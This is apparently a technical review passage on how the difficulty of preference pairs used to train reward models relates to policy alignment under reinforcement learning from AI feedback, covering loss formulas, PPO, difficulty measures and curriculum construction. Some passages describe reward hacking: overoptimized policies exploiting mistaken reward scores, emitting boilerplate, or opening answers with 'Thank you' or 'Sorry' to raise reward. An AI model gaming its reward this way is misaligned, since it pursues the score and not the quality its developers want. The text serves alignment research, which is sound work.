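# Difficulty of reward-model training data as a predictor of policy alignment after reinforcement learning from AI feedback

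## The training pipeline and the claim to be tested

Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) trains a language model to behave as its developers intend, using another language model's judgements in place of people's. This second model, the judge, compares two responses to the same prompt and labels one as better. A reward model learns from many of these labelled preference pairs to score individual responses. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the policy, the model that people will use, so that its responses earn high scores. The policy is aligned to the extent that its responses meet its developers' standard, such as being harmless, helpful or faithful to a text.

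Some pairs are harder to judge than others. Developers can inspect the pairs before running reinforcement learning, so it would be useful if difficulty predicted the policy's alignment. In *Curriculum-RLAIF*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) built a training method on the idea that difficulty matters a good deal. They connect it to known weaknesses of reward models: wrong labels, training examples too hard to learn from, and poor scoring of the new responses that appear during reinforcement learning.

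The method goes back to *Constitutional AI* (2022), by Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic. They wanted to train a harmless assistant without asking people to label harmful outputs. So they wrote 16 short principles, and a language model picked the less harmful of two responses according to one principle drawn at random. People still provided some of the feedback, with 182,831 harmlessness comparisons coming from the model and 135,296 helpfulness comparisons from people. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023), Lee, Phatale and colleagues compared AI labels with human ones. Human raters preferred summaries from the policy trained on AI labels to the starting model's 71% of the time, and summaries from the policy trained on human labels 73% of the time. The difference was not statistically significant.

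### One prompt through the pipeline

One prompt that Bai and colleagues use is "Can you help me hack into my neighbor's wifi?" Given this prompt, the starting policy, which has already had some fine-tuning on good answers, produces two responses. They differ because a language model chooses each word partly at random.

The judge receives the prompt, both responses and an instruction to choose the less harmful one. Lee and colleagues take the probabilities the judge assigns to the answers "1" and "2" and rescale them to add up to one. Judges tend to favour a response because of its position, so Lee and colleagues run every comparison twice, with the order swapped, and average the results. If the judge gives a response 0.7 when it comes first and 0.5 when it comes second, its label is 0.6. This is called a soft label because it keeps the probability, whereas a hard label would record only which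 response was preferred.

An easy pair for the wifi prompt combines a response that recommends an app called VeryEasyHack with one that declines because breaking into the network invades the neighbour's privacy and may be illegal. Both come from *Constitutional AI*, where the model wrote the refusal as a revision of its own first answer. A hard pair combines that refusal with an invented one that gives the same warning and adds that the neighbour might share a guest password if asked. Both responses in the hard pair are harmless. One judge might reward the practical suggestion, another might reward the shorter answer, and a third might change its choice when the responses are presented in a different order. The two pairs are clearly different kinds of training example, though measuring the difference is a separate problem.

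How developers produce the responses strongly affects how hard a pair is to judge. Two plain samples from one policy are often close in quality. Lin and colleagues call these random pairs and treat them as the hard end of the range. They put contrastive pairs at the easy end. In a contrastive pair, one instruction steers the model towards a good response and another towards a bad one. These pairs need no judge, because the instructions determine the label.

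### What the reward model learns from a pair

The usual link between scores and labels is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. It turns a difference in scores into a probability:

$$P(y^+ \succ y^- \mid x)=\sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y^+)-r_\phi(x,y^-)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y^+$ the preferred response and $y^-$ the other one. The symbol $\succ$ means "is preferred to". $r_\phi(x,y)$ is the score that the reward model gives to response $y$, and $\phi$ stands for the model's adjustable parameters. The function $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training looks for the parameters that make the observed labels most probable, which means minimising this loss:

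$$\mathcal{L}(\phi)=-\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y^+,y^-)\sim \mathcal{D}}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y^+)-r_\phi(x,y^-)\big)\Big]$$

$\mathcal{D}$ is the set of training pairs, and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over it. The formula depends only on the difference between the two scores, so adding five points to every response's score would not change its value.

Under this loss, a pair's difficulty affects how strongly it trains the reward model. Suppose the reward model scores the wifi refusal 2 points above the hacking advice. It then assigns the label a probability of 88%, and the loss is 0.13. If it scores one refusal 0.1 points above the other, the probability is 52% and the loss is 0.64. Training pushes the two scores apart with a strength of $1-\sigma(\text{gap})$, which is 0.12 for the easy pair and 0.48 for the hard one. The push is therefore about four times as strong for the hard pair, and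 it stays strong while the gap is small. If the judge labelled the hard pair wrongly, the push is just as strong but in the wrong direction.

Soft labels can carry the judge's doubt into the scores. With a soft label $p$, the loss weights the two possible outcomes by $p$ and $1-p$, and it is lowest when the gap between the scores equals $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$. A label of 0.9 gives a target gap of 2.2 points, while a label of 0.6 gives only 0.41. But the labels can also lose this information. When Bai and colleagues let the judge reason in writing before answering, its probabilities came out close to 0 or 1. They got better behaviour by forcing those probabilities into the range from 40% to 60%. Nearly every pair then has the same target gap of 0.41, whether the choice was obvious or a toss-up. A set of pairs can therefore vary widely in difficulty while its labels show almost none of that variation.

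### What the policy does with the scores

Reinforcement learning now drops the pairs and works with single responses. The policy writes an answer to a prompt, the reward model scores it, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty holds the policy near its starting point:

$$\max_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{X},\;y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big]\;-\;\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{X}}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

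$\mathcal{X}$ is the set of prompts. $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the policy, with parameters $\theta$, answers $x$ with $y$, and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the policy from before reinforcement learning. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is the average of $\log\big(\pi_\theta(y\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$ over the responses the policy writes. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities to responses, and it grows as those probabilities diverge. The number $\beta$ sets how heavily training penalizes this divergence.

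Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) is the standard algorithm for approaching this goal in small steps. For each batch of responses it maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\min\big(\rho\,\hat{A},\;\mathrm{clip}(\rho,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,\hat{A}\big)\Big],\qquad \rho=\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(y\mid x)}$$

where $\pi_{\mathrm{old}}$ is the policy that wrote the batch and $\rho$ is the factor by which the update has changed a response's probability. $\hat{A}$, the advantage, is how far the response's reward, less the drift penalty, came out above what a helper model had expected. The function clip cuts $\rho$ off at $1-\epsilon$ and $1+\epsilon$, with $\epsilon$ commonly 0.2. If a wifi refusal scores better than expected, PPO raises its probability, but gains nothing by raising it more than 20% in one round. (Implementations apply this word by word.) Clipping therefore limits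 each step, and the KL penalty limits the total distance travelled. Lin and colleagues print a shortened formula, with the ratio taken against $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ and no clipping. Not every RLAIF experiment uses PPO, either: Lee and colleagues used REINFORCE, a simpler and older algorithm.

### Why the pairs miss most of what the policy will write

The initial policy generates the training pairs. Bai and colleagues deliberately used the same model to write the pairs and to start reinforcement learning, but expected the pairs to match the policy's outputs only in the early phases. Reinforcement learning also used about 1.28 million prompts, of which about 965,000 had no preference pair.

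Training can move the policy far from its starting point, even with the penalty. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) gives the exact solution of the penalised objective: the ideal policy multiplies each response's original probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales. With $\beta=0.1$, a response that scores one point above another gains on it by a factor of $e^{10}$, or about 22,000. If the starting policy wrote the higher-scoring answer once for every 10,000 times it wrote its usual one, the rare answer would become about twice as common as the usual one. The reward model's training data may contain nothing like this answer. If its high score is a mistake, training makes the answer more common because of that mistake. The result is overoptimization, in which the score keeps rising while true quality stalls or falls. Bai and colleagues saw something similar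 in policies they had trained too long, which answered hostile prompts with boilerplate such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for".

The best argument for hard pairs is that, after some training, the policy no longer recommends hacking apps, so the reward model has to rank one refusal above another. Pairs that contrast an app recommendation with a refusal provide little training signal for that. But the judge's labels are least reliable on close calls, so it isn't obvious that more hard pairs would help.

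Developers can also address the mismatch directly by periodically collecting new pairs from the current policy and retraining the reward model, but this is slow. Or they can do without a separately trained reward model, as has since become common.

### AI feedback in 2026

Lee and colleagues had already tried that second route in 2023. In their method, direct-RLAIF, a small off-the-shelf judge model rates each response from 1 to 10 during reinforcement learning, and the rescaled rating serves as the reward, so no pairs are needed. Human raters preferred summaries from the resulting policy to the starting model's 74% of the time, compared with 68% for a policy whose reward model was trained on pairs labelled by the same judge.

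Many newer systems give the judge a rubric, which is a list of weighted criteria (Shan and Shao, 2026, *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*). In *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), which trains models to write research reports, a judge marks each criterion from 0 to 4. The weighted average makes up half the reward, and format, citations and tool use make up the rest. This method also uses no preference pairs. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports dropping scalar reward models for tasks that are hard to verify. Instead, the policy itself acts as the judge, and reinforcement learning on rubric-guided data improves both its judging and its writing.

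Another common design, the generative reward model, also relies on pairs. Zhong, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models*, distinguish it from the discriminative kind described above, which attaches a scoring layer to a language model. A generative reward model writes out its verdict, often after some reasoning. For *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), Nvidia trained a large language model by reinforcement learning to compare two candidate responses. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) uses such a model to compare every pair of the policy's responses to a prompt. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) trains its generative reward model on curated preference pairs, then uses it to compare each new response with a fixed reference. *RRC* (2026) trains both generative and discriminative reward models on the same 40,500 preference pairs from HelpSteer3, a dataset with human-written feedback. Where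 people supply the labels, the AI feedback begins only when the trained reward model judges the policy's responses, so this is RLAIF in a looser sense.

The difficulty of training data is a meaningful measure for any system that learns its reward from pairs, whether discriminative or generative. It does not apply to an off-the-shelf judge with a rubric, which has no set of training pairs whose difficulty could be measured. Comparisons made during reinforcement learning, as in *Nemotron-Cascade 2*, are not reward-model training data either, because they supply the reward rather than train the model that gives it.

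### Three versions of the claim

"Difficulty predicts alignment" can mean at least three things.

1. **Composition predicts alignment.** The shares of easy, intermediate and hard pairs in the training set tell us something about how aligned the policy will be.
2. **Training order predicts alignment.** With the pairs held fixed, it matters whether the reward model meets them from easy to hard (a curriculum), from hard to easy, or shuffled.
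3. **Difficulty adds to accuracy.** Difficulty still predicts alignment once we know reward-model accuracy, the share of held-out pairs in which the reward model scores the preferred response higher.

Each of these claims can hold without the others. A good mix might work equally well in any order. Order might matter a great deal even among training sets with the same mix, which Lin and colleagues test by running the same stages forwards, backwards and shuffled. Both might matter only because they make the reward model more accurate. With LLaMA-3-8B as the base model, the reward model's accuracy on harmlessness was 0.71 under conventional RLAIF and 0.77 under their curriculum. The policy's win rate, the share of comparisons in which a judge prefers its response to the base model's, rose from 0.88 to 0.93. Because accuracy and win rate rose together, a developer who saw only these figures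 could measure accuracy and ignore difficulty.

Written out, with $A$ for the policy's alignment, $Q$ for reward-model accuracy and $D$ for the difficulty of the training pairs, the third version says that

$$\mathbb{E}[A\mid Q,D]\neq\mathbb{E}[A\mid Q]$$

If the claim is right, two reward models with equal accuracy but training pairs of different difficulty should lead, on average, to policies that differ in a predictable direction. Such an effect is possible because accuracy is an imperfect guide to the resulting policy. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) found that the more accurate of two kinds of judge usually produced the worse policy. That finding does not show whether difficulty explains any of what accuracy misses.

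All three versions are about prediction, which is a weaker claim than causation. Suppose a laboratory reviews its past runs and finds that training sets with more hard pairs went with better policies. Stronger starting models alone would produce that pattern, because their responses are more uniformly good, which makes two samples harder to tell apart, and they also make better policies. Difficulty would then predict policy quality reasonably well in similar runs, but adding hard pairs would not improve the policy.

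To show that difficulty has a causal effect, an experimenter has to change it while holding everything else fixed, which is hard because other properties of the data usually change with it. In *Curriculum-RLAIF*, a 70-billion-parameter judge labels the random pairs, while the contrastive pairs take their labels from the instructions that produced them, so shifting the mix towards easy pairs also changes where the labels come from and how often they are wrong. Such confounding could also hide a real effect. Hard pairs might teach the reward model finer distinctions but also give it more wrong labels, and if the two effects cancelled, difficulty would affect every run without predicting alignment.

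## How to measure the difficulty of a preference pair

A preference pair can be hard for the people or judge model labelling it, for the reward model learning from it, or for the policy. Common measures of difficulty differ in which of these they capture and in the resources they require, and they sometimes rank the same pairs in opposite orders.

### Confidence ratings from people

The most direct method is to ask annotators how sure they are. For OpenAI's summarization dataset, annotators chose between two summaries of a Reddit post and rated their confidence in each choice from 1 to 9. Other datasets record how much better the preferred response is. HelpSteer3 has three strengths of preference, and MultiPref has two, "clear" and "slight".

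Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026), in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, tested whether the preference strengths in HelpSteer3 predict agreement between annotators. They set aside one annotator's judgement, kept the case only if all the remaining annotators preferred the same response, and checked whether the excluded annotator agreed. Agreement was 96.35% when the others' average strength was 1.5 or less, and 100% when it was higher. Strength therefore did predict agreement, but the test left out pairs on which the remaining annotators disagreed, which are probably the hardest.

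Human annotators are expensive, and they use rating scales differently. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) estimates that 19,500 expert comparisons would cost about $82,000 and take 100 days. *ResponseRank* (2025) trained reward models on MultiPref using annotators' stated preference strength, but the gain on RewardBench, a standard accuracy benchmark, was only 0.6 percentage points and not statistically significant. Annotators' response times were not a useful signal of preference strength. Because RLAIF is meant to avoid human labelling, confidence ratings are mostly used to check cheaper measures.

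### Agreement over repeated AI labels

Developers can instead give the judge model the same pair many times and count how often its verdict changes. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, defines the flip rate over $N$ repeats as

$$\mathrm{FR}=1-\frac{\max(n_A,\,n_B,\,n_{\text{tie}})}{N}$$

where $n_A$, $n_B$ and $n_{\text{tie}}$ count the verdicts for each response and for a tie. Yagubyan ran two small OpenAI judges 50 times each on 29 pairs, all chosen so that both responses were good. The flip rate averaged 13.6%, but the pairs varied widely. The median was only 4% for one judge and 6% for the other, while more than a quarter of the pairs exceeded 20%.

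This measure requires labelling each pair many times. On average, a majority vote needed 11 repeats to match the 50-run verdict 95% of the time, and 15 on the least stable pairs. The probability behind a soft label is a substitute that requires fewer runs, provided the judge answers without reasoning first.

The flip rate also depends heavily on the judge. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) showed four judges 1,200 pairs each, in both orders. When the judges had to choose a winner, they picked the same position both times on 24% to 53% of pairs, depending on the judge. A stable judge can still be wrong, as *Bias in the Loop* (2026) points out, because it may consistently repeat a bias, such as preferring the longer answer.

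Brocai and Becker (2026), in *Pair Difficulty Matters*, compared judges' stability with known differences in quality, using 200 school texts that teachers had ranked by how easy they are to understand. When the two texts in a pair were swapped, GPT-5.4-mini kept its verdict on 66% of the closest quarter of pairs and 96% of the most distant quarter. For Gemma-3-4B, a small Google model, the figures were 9% and 46%, so it was less stable on the easiest pairs than GPT-5.4-mini was on the hardest. Flip rates can therefore rank pairs by difficulty for one judge, but the same flip rate does not indicate the same difficulty for different judges.

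### Rating gaps

Many preference datasets begin with a language model rating each response separately. Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, take the difference between the two ratings as the measure:

$$M=s^+-s^-$$

Here $s^+$ and $s^-$ are the ratings of the preferred and the other response, and a small $M$ indicates a hard pair. The ratings already exist, so the measure requires no new annotation. In UltraFeedback, a widely used dataset of about 61,000 pairs, roughly half the pairs differ by less than one point. Pang and colleagues set their threshold at half a point, which classifies only 7,387 pairs, or 12%, as hard. Any statement about a dataset's share of hard pairs should therefore include the threshold used.

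Ratings can also be too coarse to separate two good responses. In Yagubyan's experiment, the two responses averaged 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10, yet the judges gave the same verdict in all 50 comparisons on about 30% of the pairs. Most of those pairs would count as hard by rating gap but easy by repeated comparison. The unanimous verdicts may reflect a real difference that the ratings missed, or a fixed habit of the judge.

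### Reward distance

A reward model gives finer-grained scores. The reward distance of a pair is

$$\Delta r=|r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)|$$

where $r$ is whichever reward model does the scoring. The Bradley-Terry formula turns this distance into a prediction about labels. A distance of 0.2 gives $\sigma(0.2)=0.55$, and a distance of 3 gives $\sigma(3)=0.95$.

If a judge's repeated labels followed these probabilities independently, twelve labels of the close pair would split about 7 to 5 on average, and all twelve would agree on only about one such pair in 1,200. Twelve labels of the distant pair would split about 11 to 1 on average, and all twelve would agree on 56% of such pairs. A single label would pick the higher-scored response 95% of the time for the distant pair. For the close pair, a majority vote over 11 labels would do so only 63% of the time, and reaching 95% would take about 270 labels.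 Relabelling can settle moderately hard pairs, but the closest ones need a very large number of labels.

These predictions depend on the scale of the scores. Dividing every score by ten would leave the ranking of pairs unchanged but turn the second probability from 0.95 into 0.57. The noise in people's choices matters too. Khorasani and colleagues write the probability as

$$P(y_1\succ y_2\mid x)=\sigma\!\left(\frac{r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)}{q(x)}\right)$$

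where $q(x)$ is the noise level for prompt $x$, which might be high if the prompt is vague. With $q=2$, a distance of 3 predicts 82% agreement instead of 95%. Labels alone reveal only the ratio, so they cannot separate a small difference in quality from a noisy prompt.

The scores can come from three kinds of model.

Lin and colleagues, in *Curriculum-RLAIF*, measured difficulty by the distance between an external reward model's scores for the two responses. They used TextEval-Llama3.1-70B, which led its category on RewardBench at the time. This model has to process every pair once. Its scores may reflect a different standard from the judge's, and a pair that is easy for a 70-billion-parameter model may be hard for the smaller one in training.

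Scoring pairs with **the reward model in training** measures their difficulty for the model that has to learn them, but the distances change as it learns. In a four-stage curriculum, the model scores all the pairs to pick the easiest quarter, then rescores the remaining three quarters, then the remaining half. This takes $1+\tfrac34+\tfrac12=\tfrac94$ passes over the data, the figure Lin and colleagues use in their compute analysis. For an 8-billion-parameter reward model, this requires about a quarter as much compute as one pass with the 70-billion-parameter scorer. For a 32-billion-parameter model, it requires about the same amount. Once the model has trained on a pair, a large distance may only show that it has memorised the label.

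**The implicit reward of direct preference optimization (DPO).** DPO trains a policy directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model. The change in a response's probability then acts as its reward, and the gap for a pair is

$$\Delta r_{\mathrm{DPO}}=\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^+\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}$$

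Qi, Xu and Jin (2025), in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, compute this gap with a preference-trained model and a copy of it from before that training. Usually neither is the model they want to train, so the same scores can be reused in several projects. But scoring each pair requires running both models on both responses.

The implicit reward is a sum over the words in a response, so length distorts it. If preference training raised the log-probability of every word by 0.01, a 300-word answer would score 3 and a 100-word answer would score 1, even if the two were equally good. Khorasani and colleagues correct for this by dividing each response's total by its length.

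The choice of scorer can change which pairs count as hard. Huang, Wu and colleagues report in *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for LLM Alignment?* that reward gaps from explicit reward models often contradict those from implicit rewards on the same data.

A pair's difficulty also depends on whether the measure keeps the sign of the score gap. Suppose the label prefers a response that the scorer rates 3 points below the other. The absolute gap is 3, so the pair counts as easy. Qi and colleagues keep the sign, so the gap is −3 and the pair counts as harder than a tie. A pair with a wrong label can therefore rank among the easiest by absolute gap and among the hardest by signed gap.

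### Validation loss and learning order

Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, measure how long a model takes to learn a kind of pair. They train a policy with DPO and follow its implicit reward gap on pairs held out from training. The learned step is the point after which the gap stays above a threshold:

$$\mathrm{LS}=\min\big\{t_0:\ \Delta r_{\mathrm{DPO}}^{(t)}>\delta\ \text{ for all } t>t_0\big\},\qquad \delta=0.4$$

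where $t$ counts training steps. Gao and colleagues followed 300 test pairs through 40 runs, covering four models and ten subsets of training data for each. The models learned the pairs in much the same order every time. That is good evidence that difficulty is partly a property of the pair and not an accident of one training run.

Finding the learned step means checking the pairs after every update, so Gao and colleagues replace it with the validation loss:

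$$\mathrm{VL}=-\log\sigma\big(\Delta r_{\mathrm{DPO}}\big)$$

Validation loss uses the gap from a model that has not trained on the pair. The dataset is split in half, and a model trained on each half scores the other. Doing this three times takes six extra models. Average validation loss and average learned step ranked the pairs very similarly, with correlations of 0.92 to 0.93 for all four models.

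The validation loss depends on the sign of the gap. It is 0.05 for a gap of 3, 0.60 for a gap of 0.2 and 3.05 for a gap of −3. A high loss can therefore mean that the pair is subtle or that its label is wrong. To see which was more common, Gao and colleagues flipped the labels of the hardest 40% of pairs, but this did not repair the damage those pairs did in training. This rules out the possibility that nearly all of those labels were wrong. A substantial minority could still have been, because if 30% were wrong, flipping every label would have made the other 70% wrong.

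Difficulty by this measure also depends on the model, since larger models could use a larger share of the hard pairs. Gao and colleagues tested the measure only with DPO. The same method could use the held-out loss of a separate reward model, but their results do not show that it would work as well.

### Two checks of reward distance against labels

If reward distance measures difficulty, people should be less sure of pairs with a small distance, and labellers should disagree about them more often. Two experiments tested this.

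In a preliminary study for *Curriculum-RLAIF*, Lin and colleagues took 500 pairs from the summarization dataset at each of four human confidence levels (2, 4, 6 and 8). As human confidence fell, AI labels from LLaMA-3.3-70B matched the human labels less often, and a reward model trained from LLaMA-3-8B with conventional RLAIF was less accurate. The reward distance given by TextEval-Llama3.1-70B also fell.

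Lin and colleagues conclude that reward distance can stand in for human assessments of difficulty. Their evidence supports this for groups of pairs, but they only graph the trend across the four levels and give no correlation coefficient, so it is unclear how well the distance would sort individual pairs. The accuracy results may also understate the AI judge's accuracy, since annotators probably mislabeled pairs more often when they were unsure, and some of the judge's apparent errors may be theirs. The study covers only summaries, while the main experiments include harmlessness and helpfulness.

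In *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025) compared reward distance with repeated AI labels. They drew 512 pairs from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of human preferences between assistant responses, and had GPT-4 label each pair 12 times. They then sorted the pairs by the reward distance their own reward model calculated and divided them into fifths.

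| | Smallest fifth of distances | Largest fifth of distances |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs with a unanimous 12–0 verdict | under 40% | over 50% |
| GPT-4's agreement with the original human labels | under 50% | 83% |

GPT-4's unanimity and its agreement with human labels both changed in the expected direction, but unanimity changed much less. Its repeated labels were often unanimous even in the fifth of pairs with the smallest distances. Independent labels following the Bradley-Terry probabilities would almost never be unanimous at a distance like 0.2. GPT-4 apparently had stable preferences on those pairs, but they matched the human labels no better than chance. Repeated labels from one judge can therefore make hard pairs look easier than they are.

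The human-agreement figures may overstate how well reward distance measures difficulty. The reward model was trained on human labels from the same dataset, probably including the labels for many of the 512 pairs. Pairs whose labels fit the general pattern would tend to have large distances, and GPT-4 would probably agree with those labels anyway. Measuring distances on held-out pairs would give a cleaner test.

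Lin, Lu and colleagues also calculated how many labels each pair would need if labels replaced the distance. Estimating a pair's preference probability to within 10 percentage points, with 95% confidence, takes 97 labels if the true probability is 50% and 35 if it is 90%. They consider this unaffordable for a whole dataset and use the distance to select training data.

### Four reasons for a small distance

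A small distance between the two responses' scores can have four causes. The responses may be about equally good, in which case the reward model learns little from the pair. They may differ in a subtle but real way, which makes the pair valuable for training. The label may be wrong, which makes the pair harmful. Or the scorer may be too weak to detect a difference that a better scorer would detect easily, in which case the pair isn't hard. Two training sets with the same share of small distances could therefore produce very different reward models.

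A weak scorer is the easiest of these to check for, because the pair can be scored again with a stronger model. If the distance grows and the new score agrees with careful human judgement, the first scorer was too weak. The choice of model can matter a great deal. In *Reliability without Validity* (2026), 21 judges scored between 0.271 and 0.875 on JudgeBench, a benchmark of difficult comparisons.

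To look for wrong labels, developers need the sign of the score gap (the preferred response's score minus the rejected response's) and preferably several scorers. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) trains ten reward models on the same pairs in different orders, then takes the mean and spread of the gap for each pair. A mean near zero suggests an ambiguous pair, while a mean below zero suggests a wrong label. But a wrongly labeled pair can also have a mean near zero if training on it raises the gap while training on similar, correctly labeled pairs lowers it. *RLTHF* (2025) reports such a mix, with wrong human labels among the pairs that are hard to annotate.

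Flipping the labels that a reward model contradicts, as shown by the sign of the gap, seems to work better than flipping the labels of the hardest pairs. A reward model in *RLTHF* contradicted 25% of the labels in HH-RLHF and 20% of those in TL;DR, a summarization dataset. Flipping those labels led to better policies after DPO, whereas Gao and colleagues gained nothing by flipping the hardest 40%. The highest-loss pairs also include some that the scorer gets right by a narrow margin, and flipping those adds errors. Since reward models trained on the same labels can share mistakes, an independent check is better still. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Data Map for Efficient Preference Data Selection and Diagnosis*, compare the labels with separately obtained quality scores and report that this improves annotation accuracy.

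Near-equal quality is harder to establish, because annotators who are forced to choose cannot report it. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) proves that when the labels for a pair split evenly, at least three explanations fit equally well: every annotator is choosing at random between responses that differ slightly, half firmly prefer each response, or all of them consider the pair a tie. Collecting more anonymous forced choices cannot distinguish these cases.

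Two changes to the labelling can. Asking the same annotators again identifies firm disagreement, because people with firm views repeat their answers. In the model that Saravanan and colleagues use,

$$D_{\text{different}}-D_{\text{same}}=\frac{\tau}{2}$$

where $D_{\text{different}}$ is the chance that two annotators disagree, $D_{\text{same}}$ is the chance that one annotator disagrees with their own earlier answer, and $\tau$ measures lasting differences between annotators. For an even split between two firm camps, the first chance is 50%, the second is zero and $\tau$ is 1. Allowing annotators to answer "tie" or abstain then separates true ties from random choice. The proof is general within their model, but their experiments use only simulated data. With an AI judge, a tie should also survive a swap in the order of the responses.

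A subtle difference should become clearer with more careful judging. *DeepResearch RewardBench* (2026) tests reward models on AI-written research reports that score within 10 points of each other on a 100-point scale. Three annotators with PhDs ranked the reports independently and agreed 63% of the time. After they discussed their disagreements, they agreed about 85% of the time. Many of these close pairs therefore probably contained a difference that the annotators could find and explain to each other. Some of the gain may come from one annotator giving way to another, which could be tested by showing the arguments to a new annotator without revealing the verdict.

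### Hard prompts and hard pairs

The difficulty of a pair also differs from the difficulty of its prompt. The wifi request is an easy prompt for a well-trained policy, but two refusals from that policy make a hard pair. A difficult mathematics problem can produce an easy pair if one response solves it, the other fails, and the judge can check the answer.

Brocai and Becker make the same argument about benchmarks. Prompts that are hard for the models being compared tend to produce responses that vary more in quality, which makes the pairs easier for a good judge. But if a prompt is so hard that every response fails, the differences in quality shrink again.

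A hard task can also be hard to judge. In *Bias in the Loop*, a coding model judging solutions to programming tasks gave more consistent repeated verdicts on easy tasks than on medium and hard ones. Harder prompts can therefore make a pair easier to judge by widening the gap in quality between the responses, or harder to judge by making that gap difficult to detect. Simple text properties such as prompt length don't directly capture either effect. Developers who want pairs of a given difficulty have to control the quality gap, and choosing harder prompts won't reliably do that.

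## How to build and order pairs of graded difficulty

Developers can control the quality gap between the responses in a pair by changing the instructions given to the model that writes them. In Curriculum-RLAIF, Lin and colleagues produce easy, intermediate and hard pairs this way, then train the reward model on them in that order. Their experiment is the most direct evidence on whether difficulty affects the policy, because they also trained reward models on the same pairs in other orders.

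### Contrastive pairs

The easy pairs come from an earlier method, *RLCD* (Yang, Klein and colleagues, 2023), which creates two versions of every prompt by adding a short description just before the assistant's reply. For the wifi request, one version could call for a "law-abiding, ethical response" and the other for an "illegal, unethical response". The answer to the law-abiding version counts as the preferred one.

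Yang and colleagues wrote 16 pairs of descriptions for harmlessness, to match the 16 principles in *Constitutional AI*, and one pair for helpfulness. They also attached the opposite description to the assistant's earlier replies in the conversation, which increased the contrast. The two descriptions in a pair should otherwise be worded as similarly as possible, because the reward model can learn any other difference between the two sets of answers. An easy pair can therefore teach a shortcut. In early experiments with descriptions that mentioned politeness, the policy soon learned to begin most answers with "Thank you" or "Sorry", which raised its reward.

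The main argument for contrastive pairs is that their labels are more accurate. In one example, a user wants to spread an insulting claim about someone. Two ordinary samples from LLaMA-7B both helped the user do it, and the same model, acting as judge, gave them probabilities of 0.42 and 0.58. That was fairly decisive for this judge, since about 60% of its labels were closer to even. In the contrastive pair, one answer warned that the claim could seriously damage the person's life, and the other urged the user on. Yang and colleagues accept that examples near the boundary normally help a classifier, but argue that they may do more harm than good when nobody can label them accurately.

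They also had an AI judge relabel the same contrastive pairs, to separate the effect of the labels from that of the pairs. When LLaMA-7B both wrote and judged the pairs, GPT-4 preferred the policy trained on the original labels in 86% of comparisons for both harmlessness and helpfulness. With LLaMA-30B in both roles, the figures were 55% for harmlessness and 47% for helpfulness. On a third task, writing story outlines, the policy trained on the relabelled pairs won 64% of comparisons.

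With a weak judge, changing the source of the labels can make a very large difference even when the pairs stay the same. The difference is much smaller with a stronger judge, and sometimes favours the judge. An experiment that changes difficulty and label source together therefore has to rule out label source as an explanation for its results.

### Bridging pairs

Lin and colleagues fill the space between contrastive and random pairs with bridging pairs, which combine one steered response with one plain sample.

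| Kind of pair | Preferred response | Other response | Source of the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive (easy) | Positive instruction | Negative instruction | Instructions |
| Bridging (intermediate) | Positive instruction | Plain sample | Instructions |
| Bridging (intermediate) | Plain sample | Negative instruction | Instructions |
| Random (hard) | Plain sample | Plain sample | AI judge |

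The curriculum has four stages: contrastive pairs, the two kinds of bridging pair, and random pairs. Only the random pairs, a quarter of the total, need AI labels, so labelling takes a quarter of the compute it does in conventional RLAIF.

A simple model shows why this construction produces graded difficulty. Suppose the quality of responses varies normally with a standard deviation of 1, and each instruction shifts the average by 1.5, up or down. The average gap $m$ is then 3 for a contrastive pair and 1.5 for a bridging pair. For a random pair the average absolute gap is 1.13. The instructions give the wrong label when chance variation outweighs the shift, which happens with probability

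$$P(\text{wrong label})=\Phi\!\left(-\frac{m}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. This gives 1.7% for contrastive pairs and 14% for bridging pairs. The smaller quality gap that makes bridging pairs harder also makes their labels less reliable.

Lin and colleagues found that the assumed preferences were wrong in 1.2% to 15.4% of cases, depending on the model and the task, so even labels that need no judge contain some noise.

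The grading was checked using reward distance, rescaled from 0 to 5. The most common distance fell from near 5 in the first stage to near 0 in the last. Neighbouring stages overlapped considerably, as the simple model would predict, so a pair's stage is only a rough guide to its difficulty.

### Results with the full curriculum

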